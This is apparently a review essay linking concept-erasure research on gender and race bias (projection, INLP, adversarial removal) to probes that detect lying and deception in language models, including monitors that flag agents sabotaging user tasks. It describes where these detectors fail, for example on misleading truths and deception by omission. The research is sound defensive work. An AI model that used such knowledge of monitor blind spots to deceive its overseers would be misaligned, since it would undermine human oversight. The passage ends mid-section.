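# What Truth and Deception Probing Can Learn from Concept Erasure Work on Demographic Bias

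## Probes, concept directions and erasure

Concept erasure methods edit the numbers inside a neural network so that a classifier can no longer read a chosen property from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers developed these methods mainly to reduce demographic bias. Truth and deception probing uses much of the same mathematics to train a small classifier, called a probe, that reads a language model's internal numbers and estimates whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. Erasure by projection dates back to 2016, and its literature contains many examples of removals that looked complete but were not. Deception probing is newer and is moving towards practical use. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) describes probes, built at the research organisation FAR.AI, that flag AI agents sabotaging the task a user gave them.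 How far the lessons of concept erasure apply to deception probing depends partly on definitions, because people in both fields use words like "erased" and "truth" loosely.

### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's vector using its previous value and the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to assign a probability to every possible next token.

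Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so it matters which token a probe reads. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example "The earth is round", where the hidden state for "The" cannot contain anything about whether the sentence is true, but the one for "round" can. Truth probes therefore usually read a token at or near the end. Levinstein and Herrmann also prefer fairly late layers, because they reason that a model has to process grammar and word meaning before it can evaluate whether a claim is true.

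Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested where LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, stores the truth of a statement. They gave it a prompt ending in the claim that Chicago is in Canada, which it had to mark TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". This pushed the model towards TRUE in three places: the city's name, the end of the sentence and its full stop, and the last tokens before the answer. Marks and Tegmark thought the hidden states at the end of the sentence probably stored the statement's truth, so they trained their probes there.

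### Training a linear probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a classifier that learns to predict a property of an input from the hidden state a model computes for it at some layer. The probe receives only the hidden state, not the text, and is trained on a dataset that labels each input with the property while the model stays frozen. For truth, the inputs might be short statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).

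A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h plus a constant b. Hollinsworth and colleagues call logistic regression on one layer and one token the most studied kind of probe. It uses the logistic function to convert the probe's output into a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b to make the labels as probable as possible. The weight vector w is one candidate for a concept direction, a vector in hidden-state space along which one can read the concept.

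Another candidate direction needs no training. It is the mean hidden state of the true statements minus the mean hidden state of the false ones, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark point out that this difference of class means can differ from the direction logistic regression finds, and a made-up case in which hidden states have only two coordinates shows how. Truth adds t to the first coordinate, where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. An unrelated feature, such as the sentence's formality, adds f, which ranges from −3 to 3, to both coordinates. Every statement then sits at the point (t + f, f). When plotted, the true statements form a slanted line segment, and the false ones form a parallel segment two units to the left.

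The difference of means, θ, is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction along which truth was added. Logistic regression instead converges towards weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels f and leaves t. These weights classify better than θ but are less accurate as an estimate of the direction in which truth is stored. Marks and Tegmark multiply θ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix when classifying data like the training data, which moves it towards the logistic regression direction. They use θ unchanged when intervening on the model, and they found that it changed the model's outputs more than the directions from other probes did.

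The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. In the two-coordinate case, with f spread evenly, the logistic probe has an AUROC of 1, and reading along the difference of means gives about 0.78. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes probes easy to compare, but anyone running a probe must still choose the score at which to raise an alarm. Whatever the AUROC, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers produces a hundred false alarms for every ten thousand honest answers.

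A high score also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is reliably wrong, then reversing his advice. The forecasts are good and all the information comes from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, since he trades on his own predictions. Borrowing from the philosopher Harding, they would call a pattern a representation of truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can sometimes be mistaken. Swapping experiments like the one with Toronto give evidence about whether the model uses a pattern, which probe accuracy alone does not provide.

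### Projecting a direction out

The basic erasure step starts from a trained probe. The probe's score depends on h only through w·h, so it is enough to subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

Now w·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe gives every input the same score. The vectors whose dot product with w is zero make up the nullspace of w, hence the name nullspace projection.

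In the two-coordinate case, the logistic probe's boundary is the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. True statements lie below and to the right of the line, false ones lie above and to the left, and w is perpendicular to it. Projection moves every point parallel to w onto the line. The probe classified points by which side of the line they were on, so it can no longer distinguish true statements from false ones.

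But each statement lands at (f + t/2, f + t/2), so the true ones still sit a little further up the diagonal than the false ones, and a fresh probe trained on the projected points has an AUROC of about 0.65. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore train a new classifier after each projection and project again until no linear classifier can detect the concept, a method they call iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In two dimensions, a second round would remove the rest of the truth signal, but also all of f. The best direction for reading a concept is not always the best one to remove. Here, projecting out the difference of means would have worked better, because every point would land at (0, f), with f intact and no trace of t.

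### Guardedness

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues call a set of vectors guarded for an attribute, with respect to a class of classifiers, if no classifier in that class can predict the attribute better than by always guessing the most common label. Their results show why the definition has to specify the class. They removed gender from GloVe vectors, an older kind of representation with one fixed vector per word. A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the removal, and its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A neural network with one small hidden layer, trained on the same edited vectors, reached 85.0%, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance. Calling an attribute "erased against nonlinear classifiers" is therefore too vague. Guarding also depends on the population, and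 they warn that gender may be guarded across a whole set of biographies but still be predictable among the nurses alone.

Later definitions replace accuracy with a loss, a numerical penalty for bad predictions. In *LEACE* (2023), which takes its name from an exact formula for linear erasure, vectors are linearly guarded when no linear predictor achieves a lower loss, for any convex loss function, than a predictor that outputs the same constant every time. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, express a similar idea as information:

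I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

Here Z is the concept, X the hidden state and V the class of classifiers. H_V(Z) is the best average log loss a member of V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Z | X) is the best it can reach with X. The hidden states are guarded if the difference is below some small ε. If V contained every possible function, the difference would be ordinary mutual information, and zero would mean that X carried no information about Z. When V is restricted to linear classifiers, zero means only that they predict Z no better with X than without it, and a nonlinear classifier might still recover Z from X.

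In one example, four equal clusters of points sit at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners share a label. Both classes have their mean at the centre, so no linear predictor beats a constant on any convex loss. But a straight line that cuts off one corner labels three of the four clusters correctly, so the same points fail the 2020 definition, which is based on accuracy. A classifier with four linear outputs can also identify which corner a point is in, and therefore its label. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell use this kind of arrangement to show how a later classifier can recover an "erased" concept. Calling a concept "erased" is therefore meaningful only with respect to a stated class of classifiers, and a careful claim also specifies the loss and the data.

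### False statements, mistakes, lies and deception

With gender, people at least mostly agree about what the labels in these datasets refer to. With truth and deception they often do not. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate three things: what the model states, what it believes, and what is the case. They treat as a belief whatever answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. That is a working definition, and whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense remains disputed. It does allow cases like these to be told apart:

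| The model states that Australia's capital is | It represents the capital as | The statement is | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | false | an honest mistake |
| Sydney | Canberra | false | a known falsehood |
| Canberra | Sydney | true | also a known falsehood |

Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly accept the counterintuitive last row, because their target is a statement the model believes to be false, and such a statement can be true. A probe that tracked the facts would give different results from one that tracked the model's beliefs on the first and last rows. Marks and Tegmark, who define truth as factual correctness, largely avoid this problem by using only statements so simple that the model very probably gets them right.

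Even when a model's answer contradicts a probe, the model may not be lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with model answers on three question-answering datasets, using the small models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure. Cases where both were confident and only the probe was right were common on just one dataset.

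Deception is a pattern of behaviour rather than a property of a sentence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term strategic deception for a system that systematically tries to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome. Roleplay may involve known falsehoods without that aim. Recognising strategic deception requires knowing what the system would do if its audience believed something else. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. They suspect that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is closer to the dog. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security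 Institute, raise the same doubt about lying. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to say it as a reflex, and it would not be lying in either case.

People can also deceive without saying anything false. They often deceive by omission, which is not lying according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, because a lie requires a statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites the American perjury case of a Mr Bronston, who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account and replied that his company had had one for about six months. The answer was true but hid the personal accounts he had also held. Berger uses the case to argue against Smith and colleagues' suggestion that a detector of known falsehoods would also catch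 strategic deception, and found that truth probes flagged outright lies more reliably than misleading truths. Smith and colleagues do propose a partial remedy, which is to question the model afterwards and run the detector on its replies, but this works only if someone asks the right question. If someone had asked Bronston directly about personal accounts, he would have had to admit them, lie or refuse to answer.

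### Locating, removing and monitoring

People use probes and projections for three jobs, and success means something different in each. One is to locate a concept, by finding which hidden states carry it and along which direction. A single good direction may be enough for this, if changing the hidden states along it changes the model's behaviour as expected.

Removing a concept is far harder than locating it, because every classifier in the specified class has to fail. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues found that gender in word vectors was spread over dozens to hundreds of directions, so deleting the most obvious one left much of the gender information recoverable. Their motive was fairness, since hiring and loan decisions should not depend on an applicant's gender or race. *LEACE* adds a scientific motive, which is to help locate a concept by deleting it and observing how the model's behavior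 changes.

Monitoring does not change a model's hidden states. Hollinsworth and colleagues use "monitor" to mean a trusted system that flags particular behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. A monitor can work from a single trace of deception, but that trace must remain reliable on unlabelled inputs and produce few false alarms. How reliable the monitor must be depends on what people want to use it for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish the modest hope that lie detectors will be one auditing tool among several from the stronger hope that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. In June 2026, they judged the stronger hope to be well beyond current methods.

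Researchers removed gender and race from representations so that a classifier could not use them. Deception usually needs to stay detectable, because a model whose hidden states no longer reveal it might deceive just as often. A trace that survives projection is therefore a defect when the goal is erasure, but it could serve as a backup signal for monitoring. The question is which lessons from a decade of concept erasure are useful for detecting deception.

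## Removing gender and race by projection (2016–2020)

The first erasure methods worked on word embeddings, which store one fixed vector for each word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the difference between two vectors often captures a relation, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

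### A gender direction in word vectors

To find where the embedding stored gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she–he and daughter–son, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words have several meanings ("to grandfather a regulation" has no counterpart with "grandmother"). Still, the first principal component of the differences explained most of their variation. Bolukbasi and colleagues called it the gender direction g and measured a word's bias by its cosine with g. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine was 0.08.

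Their main debiasing method has two steps. The first, neutralizing, projects g out of the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, then rescales the result to length 1.

Equalizing takes a pair such as grandmother and grandfather and replaces the parts of their vectors outside g with the pair's average, so the two words differ only along g. A neutralized word such as "babysit" has no component along g, so it is then equally distant from grandmother and grandfather.

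Words such as "queen" should keep their gender, so researchers have to decide which words to leave unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with 218 gender-specific words and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words from a vocabulary of three million. *OSCaR* (2020), which proposes a gentler correction, argues that projection can also weaken the link between "pregnant" and words like "mother", which helps a system work out whom a text refers to.

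The method did well in Bolukbasi and colleagues' own evaluation. They generated the 150 strongest analogies to she–he and showed each to ten crowd workers. A majority of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before debiasing and in 6% afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of word similarity stayed almost the same.

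They also noticed a harder problem they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of these words is explicitly gendered. They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" dropped down the list of occupations nearest to "softball". But they had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity is legitimate, so they offered only examples as evidence that indirect bias had shrunk. "Mathematician" and "geometry", for instance, are both associated with men but are also related in meaning.

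### Adversarial removal and the second classifier

Projection edits vectors after training. Another approach changes the training to keep the attribute out of the hidden states. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this approach on small neural networks that read tweets. The networks learned to predict either a tweet's sentiment, using labels based on emojis in the original tweet, or whether the tweet mentioned another user.

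The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets and are predictions based on each author's location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors. The race labels are therefore close to dialect labels, which makes them unusually easy to predict from text. For gender and age, they used tweets by 436 people whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. They balanced every dataset so that random guessing would be right half the time.

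Learning about race would not have helped any of these networks with its task, yet a new classifier trained on their hidden states recovered race with 64.5% accuracy from the sentiment network and 71.5% from the mention network.

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which reads the hidden state h(x) and learns to predict the protected attribute z. The rest of the network learns its own task y while making the adversary worse:

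- the adversary minimizes L(adv(h(x)), z)
- the encoder and the task classifier c minimize L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

A "gradient reversal layer" sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes hidden states forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so training updates the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse.

This appeared to work. After 50 passes through the sentiment data, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. The same thing happened on the other tasks, where the adversary also ended near 50%:

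| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

An adversary at chance shows only that its current weights fail to recover the attribute. The encoder keeps changing during training, so the adversary has to keep adapting, whereas an attacker trains on a fixed encoder for as long as it needs. Elazar and Goldberg were surprised by the gap in accuracy between the two and checked whether the encoder had merely memorized how to remove the attributes from its training tweets, but attackers recovered the attributes from those tweets too.

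Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten, or with the adversarial weight λ raised to 5, the network could no longer learn sentiment. When Elazar and Goldberg skewed the data so that sentiment and race were correlated, the attacker reached 60.6% after standard adversarial training, and a larger adversary made the leakage worse.

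The next year, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, complicated this result by testing the gender and age attackers on new data. Without adversarial training, the age attacker scored 67.9% on held-out tweets from the original collection but only 50.3% to 51.0% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. The gender attacker fell from 56.8% to below 52% even on other Twitter samples. With adversarial training, scores on new data were mostly near 50% too, though the age attacker scored 55.1% on blogs. The attackers had apparently learned quirks of the original collection of tweets. Twenty-eight people could not tell the writers' gender from the tweets where the attackers had identified it most confidently.

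Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, which Elazar and Goldberg's classifier had predicted with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 unseen tweets from the same corpus. The failed transfer also doesn't prove that the hidden states of blog posts contain nothing about age, since a new attacker trained on blogs might find a different pattern. But a classifier that can detect an attribute only in the corpus it was trained on is weak evidence of bias in use, and a deception monitor with the same limitation would be useless.

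### Gender in the neighbourhood

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined how much gender information remained in word embeddings after debiasing. They compared two debiased embeddings with their originals. One was the projected embedding from 2016. The other was GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate, so that users could drop it. For both, they excluded explicitly gendered words and labelled the rest male-biased or female-biased by their position along the he − she direction in the original embedding.

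They ran these tests:

- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, let an algorithm sort them into two clusters without seeing the labels, and checked how well the clusters matched gender.
- **Recovery.** They trained a nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.
- **Bias by neighbours.** For each word they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had been male-biased, and correlated this share with the word's own original bias. They repeated this for a list of professions.

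| Test | 2016 projection: before | after | GN-GloVe: standard GloVe | debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovery | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

They also ran WEAT, an existing association test that compares how close two groups of words lie to two other groups. In both debiased embeddings, male and female first names still differed significantly in their closeness to career versus family words, mathematics versus art words, and science versus art words.

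The reason is mostly geometry. The dot product of two words splits into a part along g and a part outside it:

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥

Neutralizing deletes the first term. For two occupations with the average cosine of 0.08, that term is 0.0064, so removing it barely changes their similarity. Removing it matters more for strongly gendered pairs that have little else in common, like "softball" and "receptionist". Generally, though, words with the same stereotype stay close together, so "nurse" moves away from "she" but remains next to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argued that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They worried more about these remaining similarities than about the analogies, because a program that screens CVs could learn to prefer men from stereotyped words without using "he" or "she".

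The labels were positions along he − she, so the recovery test measures whether the remaining coordinates predict the one that projection deleted. They do, so the deleted coordinate was largely redundant. The neighbour test is harder to interpret. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may keep male-biased neighbours because it belongs with other scientific words, many of which were male-biased. If so, some of the remaining correlation comes from ordinary meaning, and even a perfect eraser that preserved meaning would not bring it to zero.

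*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) defends projection with a proof. Embeddings like GloVe implicitly compress a large table M, whose entry M(w, x) records how strongly words w and x occur together. Call w unbiased with respect to the pair man–woman if M(w, man) = M(w, woman). If the compression loses nothing, M(w, x) is the dot product of w's vector with a second "context" vector for x, and under the proof's assumptions context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors. Then w is unbiased exactly when w·(man − woman) = 0. Projecting out man − woman makes this dot product zero, and the resulting vectors are equivalent to ones trained on a text without the bias.

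The 2016 method broke two conditions of the guarantee. It removed only the first principal component of the pair differences instead of their full span, and it first rescaled the vectors to length 1, which discards the information in their length. Even when these conditions are met, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. Policewoman − policeman may point in a different direction from woman − man, so a word can be unbiased for one pair and biased for the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the clusters Gonen and Goldberg found after removing a handful of pairs.

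They also proved that WEAT overestimates bias and showed that its results are easy to manipulate. "Door" scores as more male than "curtain" if the comparison words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female if they are "man" and "woman". Both results are highly statistically significant. The association tests are therefore the weakest part of Gonen and Goldberg's case, but the clustering and recovery results do not depend on WEAT.

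Gonen and Goldberg expected adversarial debiasing of word vectors to be as superficial as projection, but had not tried it. Kenna (2021) tried it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* and got lower clustering accuracy than with projection (66% against 88.9%) and a lower neighbour correlation (0.431 against 0.693). The embedding covered only 1,312 words from Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, and Kenna did not train a fresh attacker on it, so the results are weak evidence about larger embeddings.

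### Iterative nullspace projection

If a few chosen pairs do not cover all the directions that carry gender, an obvious next step is to let classifiers find the directions. That is what INLP does. For vectors X with labels Z, the loop is:

1. Start with P equal to the identity matrix, which changes nothing.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the projected vectors PX.
3. Add its weights to the list of directions to remove, and recompute P as the projection onto the space orthogonal to the whole list.
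4. Return to step 2, and stop when no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

A classifier with two classes has one weight vector, so each round removes one direction. With k classes it has up to k.

Each new weight vector w₂ is orthogonal to the earlier w₁ if training starts from w₂ = 0 and uses gradient descent on a convex loss. For a linear classifier, the gradient on an example x is a multiple of x, so w₂ is always a sum of multiples of inputs. All the inputs have already passed through the first projection, so each satisfies w₁·x = 0, and therefore w₁·w₂ = 0. This means that the order of the projections does not matter and that a later round never brings back what an earlier round removed. Without orthogonality, the product of the projections would not in general be a projection. The implementation does not rely on these training conditions because it computes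 P from all the collected directions at once, which also prevents numerical errors from building up.

Ravfogel and colleagues also show that if a round removes the unit direction w, the distance between two vectors x and x′ changes by at most |w·x − w·x′|. Two words with equal gender components therefore stay the same distance apart, which suggests that the projection preserves their similarity in meaning. It also explains why male-biased words still cluster together after one direction is removed.

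The stopping rule is less strict in practice than in principle, because the published algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds for GloVe vectors and up to 300 for BERT, an early language model from Google. Three hundred is a lot for hidden states of 768 numbers, the size in the base version of BERT. More rounds remove more of the attribute, but also more of the other information in the vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the number they chose in one experiment as somewhat arbitrary.

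On GloVe vectors, they trained the classifiers on 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words, holding some out for testing. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 49.3%. The radial-kernel classifier that had still detected gender after the 2016 method no longer could, but a small neural network reached 85.0%. The overlap between clusters and gender, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match, fell from 100% to 0.31%, and the three WEAT associations were no longer significant. But bias by neighbours changed little, with the correlation falling from 0.852 to 0.734.

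Ravfogel and colleagues compared the effects of removing two sets of ten directions. After they removed the differences of the ten word pairs from 2016, a linear classifier could still tell male-biased from female-biased words with 80.7% accuracy. After they removed ten directions that INLP had learned, accuracy was 54.4%. Removing all the hand-picked directions, and not just their principal component, was therefore far from enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem in defence of projection is correct, but the relevant directions it requires removing include many that nobody would think to list.

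The procedure did surprisingly little damage to the vectors. Their agreement with human judgements of word similarity rose on every test Ravfogel and colleagues tried, in one case from a correlation of 0.373 to 0.489, though they could only guess why. The change was visible in the nearest neighbours of first names. The nearest neighbour of "robert" went from "richard" to "pattinson", and that of "sophia" from "anna" to "hagia".

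INLP can also leave a trace of its own in the data. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) fits the projection on a whole dataset and then examines that same dataset. In the simplest case, the projection removes the direction between the two class means, so both classes end up with the same mean. Removing one example from class 0 then shifts the mean of the remaining class 0 examples slightly away from it, which leaves the example closer to the mean of class 1. A classifier that assigns each held-out example to the nearer mean will therefore get practically every one wrong.

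An accuracy of 0% is as informative as 100%, because one can reverse the predictions. Johansson found the same tendency with INLP on product reviews, where accuracy fell far below chance within a few rounds and examples tended to sit next to examples with the opposite label. He could often reconstruct the original labels perfectly by grouping the least similar examples, especially when there were many more dimensions than examples. This worked even on random vectors that originally contained no information about the labels. The effect does not arise if one fits the projection on separate data, and it does little harm if the only aim is to train a classifier. It would be a serious problem for someone who published a "cleaned" dataset, because others might be able to recover the labels.

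### Tweets, biographies and the TPR gap

Researchers usually remove gender from vectors to make decisions fairer, so they also needed a way to measure the fairness of those decisions. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) provided a measure and a dataset that many later papers reused. The dataset contains 397,340 short biographies from web pages, each beginning with a sentence of the form "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The occupation in that sentence is the label, which a classifier has to predict from the rest of the text. The 28 occupations range from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406), from most to least common, and each biography's binary gender label comes from its pronouns.

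The true positive rate, or TPR, for women nurses is the share of women nurses whom the classifier correctly recognizes as nurses. The TPR gap for an occupation y is the difference between the genders:

Gap(y) = P(Ŷ = y | woman, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | man, Y = y)

Here Y is the true occupation and Ŷ is the predicted one. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that women had a lower TPR than men mainly in occupations with few women, and they proved that such a gap makes the imbalance worse. Suppose women make up 20% of an occupation, and a recruiter's classifier correctly identifies 60% of the women in it but 80% of the men. Women then make up 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.64), or just under 16%, of the people it correctly identifies.

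Deleting first names, pronouns and titles reduced the gaps but did not close them. When the classifier used word vectors, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.86 to 0.71. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting these words to auditioning musicians behind a curtain. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender, so many orchestras also put down a carpet.

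Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to a trained network. They fitted the projection on its last hidden layer and retrained only the final linear layer on the projected vectors. The idea is that a linear layer cannot use information that no linear classifier can recover, although a layer with many outputs can get around this by combining them, as with the four clusters.

They first used the tweets labelled by race, with equal numbers from each group and of each sentiment. They varied the share of positive tweets that came from speakers of African-American English. At a share of 0.5, race and sentiment are unrelated, and at 0.8 an author's race predicts the sentiment label well.

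| Share of positive tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy, original | after INLP | TPR gap, original | after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The original network became more accurate as the data became more skewed, presumably because it was using race as a shortcut. If INLP had removed only the shortcut, accuracy at 0.8 should have returned to roughly the balanced level of 76%. It fell to 67%, so the projection probably removed some information about sentiment too. At 0.8, the first 180 rounds narrowed the gap a great deal and lowered accuracy only slightly. Most of the loss in accuracy came in later rounds.

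For the biographies they combined the 28 gaps into one number, the square root of the average squared gap, and compared three ways of turning a text into a vector:

| Representation | Profession accuracy, original | after INLP | TPR gap, original | after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Summed word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT hidden state | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

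With BERT, INLP roughly halved the gap but lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470. For summed word vectors it fell to 0.425, well below what De-Arteaga and colleagues had achieved by deleting names and pronouns, even though INLP left them in the text. In the word-count version, where the effect on individual words is visible, the projection most affected "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her". A little further down the list were "specializes", "english" and "practices", which either hint at gender in ways that are hard to see or correlated with it by chance.

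### Guarded overall, readable among nurses

An invented example shows how gender can be guarded across a whole dataset and still leak among nurses, as Ravfogel and colleagues warned. Take 100 women, of whom 80 are nurses and 20 surgeons, and 100 men, of whom 20 are nurses and 80 surgeons. After erasure, suppose that each person's vector has just one coordinate left, which is either high or low, and that a classifier predicts "nurse" when it is high:

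| Group | High (predicted nurse) | Low (predicted surgeon) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 women nurses | 50 | 30 |
| 20 women surgeons | 0 | 20 |
| 20 men nurses | 20 | 0 |
| 80 men surgeons | 30 | 50 |

Half the women and half the men have high values, so across all 200 people no classifier of any kind can learn anything about gender from the coordinate. Among nurses, however, every person with a low value is a woman, so the coordinate predicts gender within that group with an AUROC of 0.69. The classifier's decisions are also unfair, because it correctly identifies all of the male nurses as nurses but only 62.5% of the female nurses.

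Ravfogel and colleagues therefore changed the loop for the tweets and biographies. In each round, they picked one profession (or one sentiment) at random and trained the gender or race classifier only on examples from that class. This pushes INLP to remove gender or race information within each class, which is where the TPR gap is measured. It also stops the classifier from scoring well by using profession as a proxy for gender, a problem that later work examined. The smaller TPR gaps in both tables come from this modified loop.

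More recent work suggests that guarding only the whole population can be worse than doing nothing. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) consider a classifier that treats two groups identically overall. They point out that if an outcome is more common in one group than in the other, the classifier's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least that difference. In the invented example the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the classifier misclassifies 30% of the women and 30% of the men.

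Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two tasks with chest X-rays. Most well-known methods failed to remove the demographic information, so the main comparison used the one that worked, a nonlinear eraser. On a benchmark called Dutch, removing group membership from the dataset as a whole lowered its decodability from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance. But decodability within outcome classes rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79, and the gap in error rates between the groups grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The AUROC for the prediction task fell from 0.90 to 0.71. When they removed group membership within each class instead, the gap was 0.03 and the AUROC was 0.89.

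Guarding within classes did not always help. On a benchmark about crime in American communities, it lowered within-class decodability from 0.66 to 0.57, but the gap in error rates still rose from 0.20 to 0.28. Removing group membership from the dataset as a whole produced the same increase.

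## Correlated labels mislead the probe (2021–2022)

Besides making decisions fairer, erasure can help show how a model works. If a model relies on some property of a text, removing that property from its hidden states should make it worse at its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method, using INLP as the eraser. The method seemed to fix the main weakness of ordinary probing, which finds information without showing whether the model uses it. But INLP itself depends on probes to find what to erase. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that when a concept is correlated with the model's task, these probes can also pick up features of the task, so INLP can erase the wrong features.

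### Amnesic probing

To study how BERT predicts words, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase one grammatical property from the last layer's hidden states. They then passed the result to the unchanged output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it was right 94% of the time, which is unsurprising because the input in this version of the test contained the word itself.

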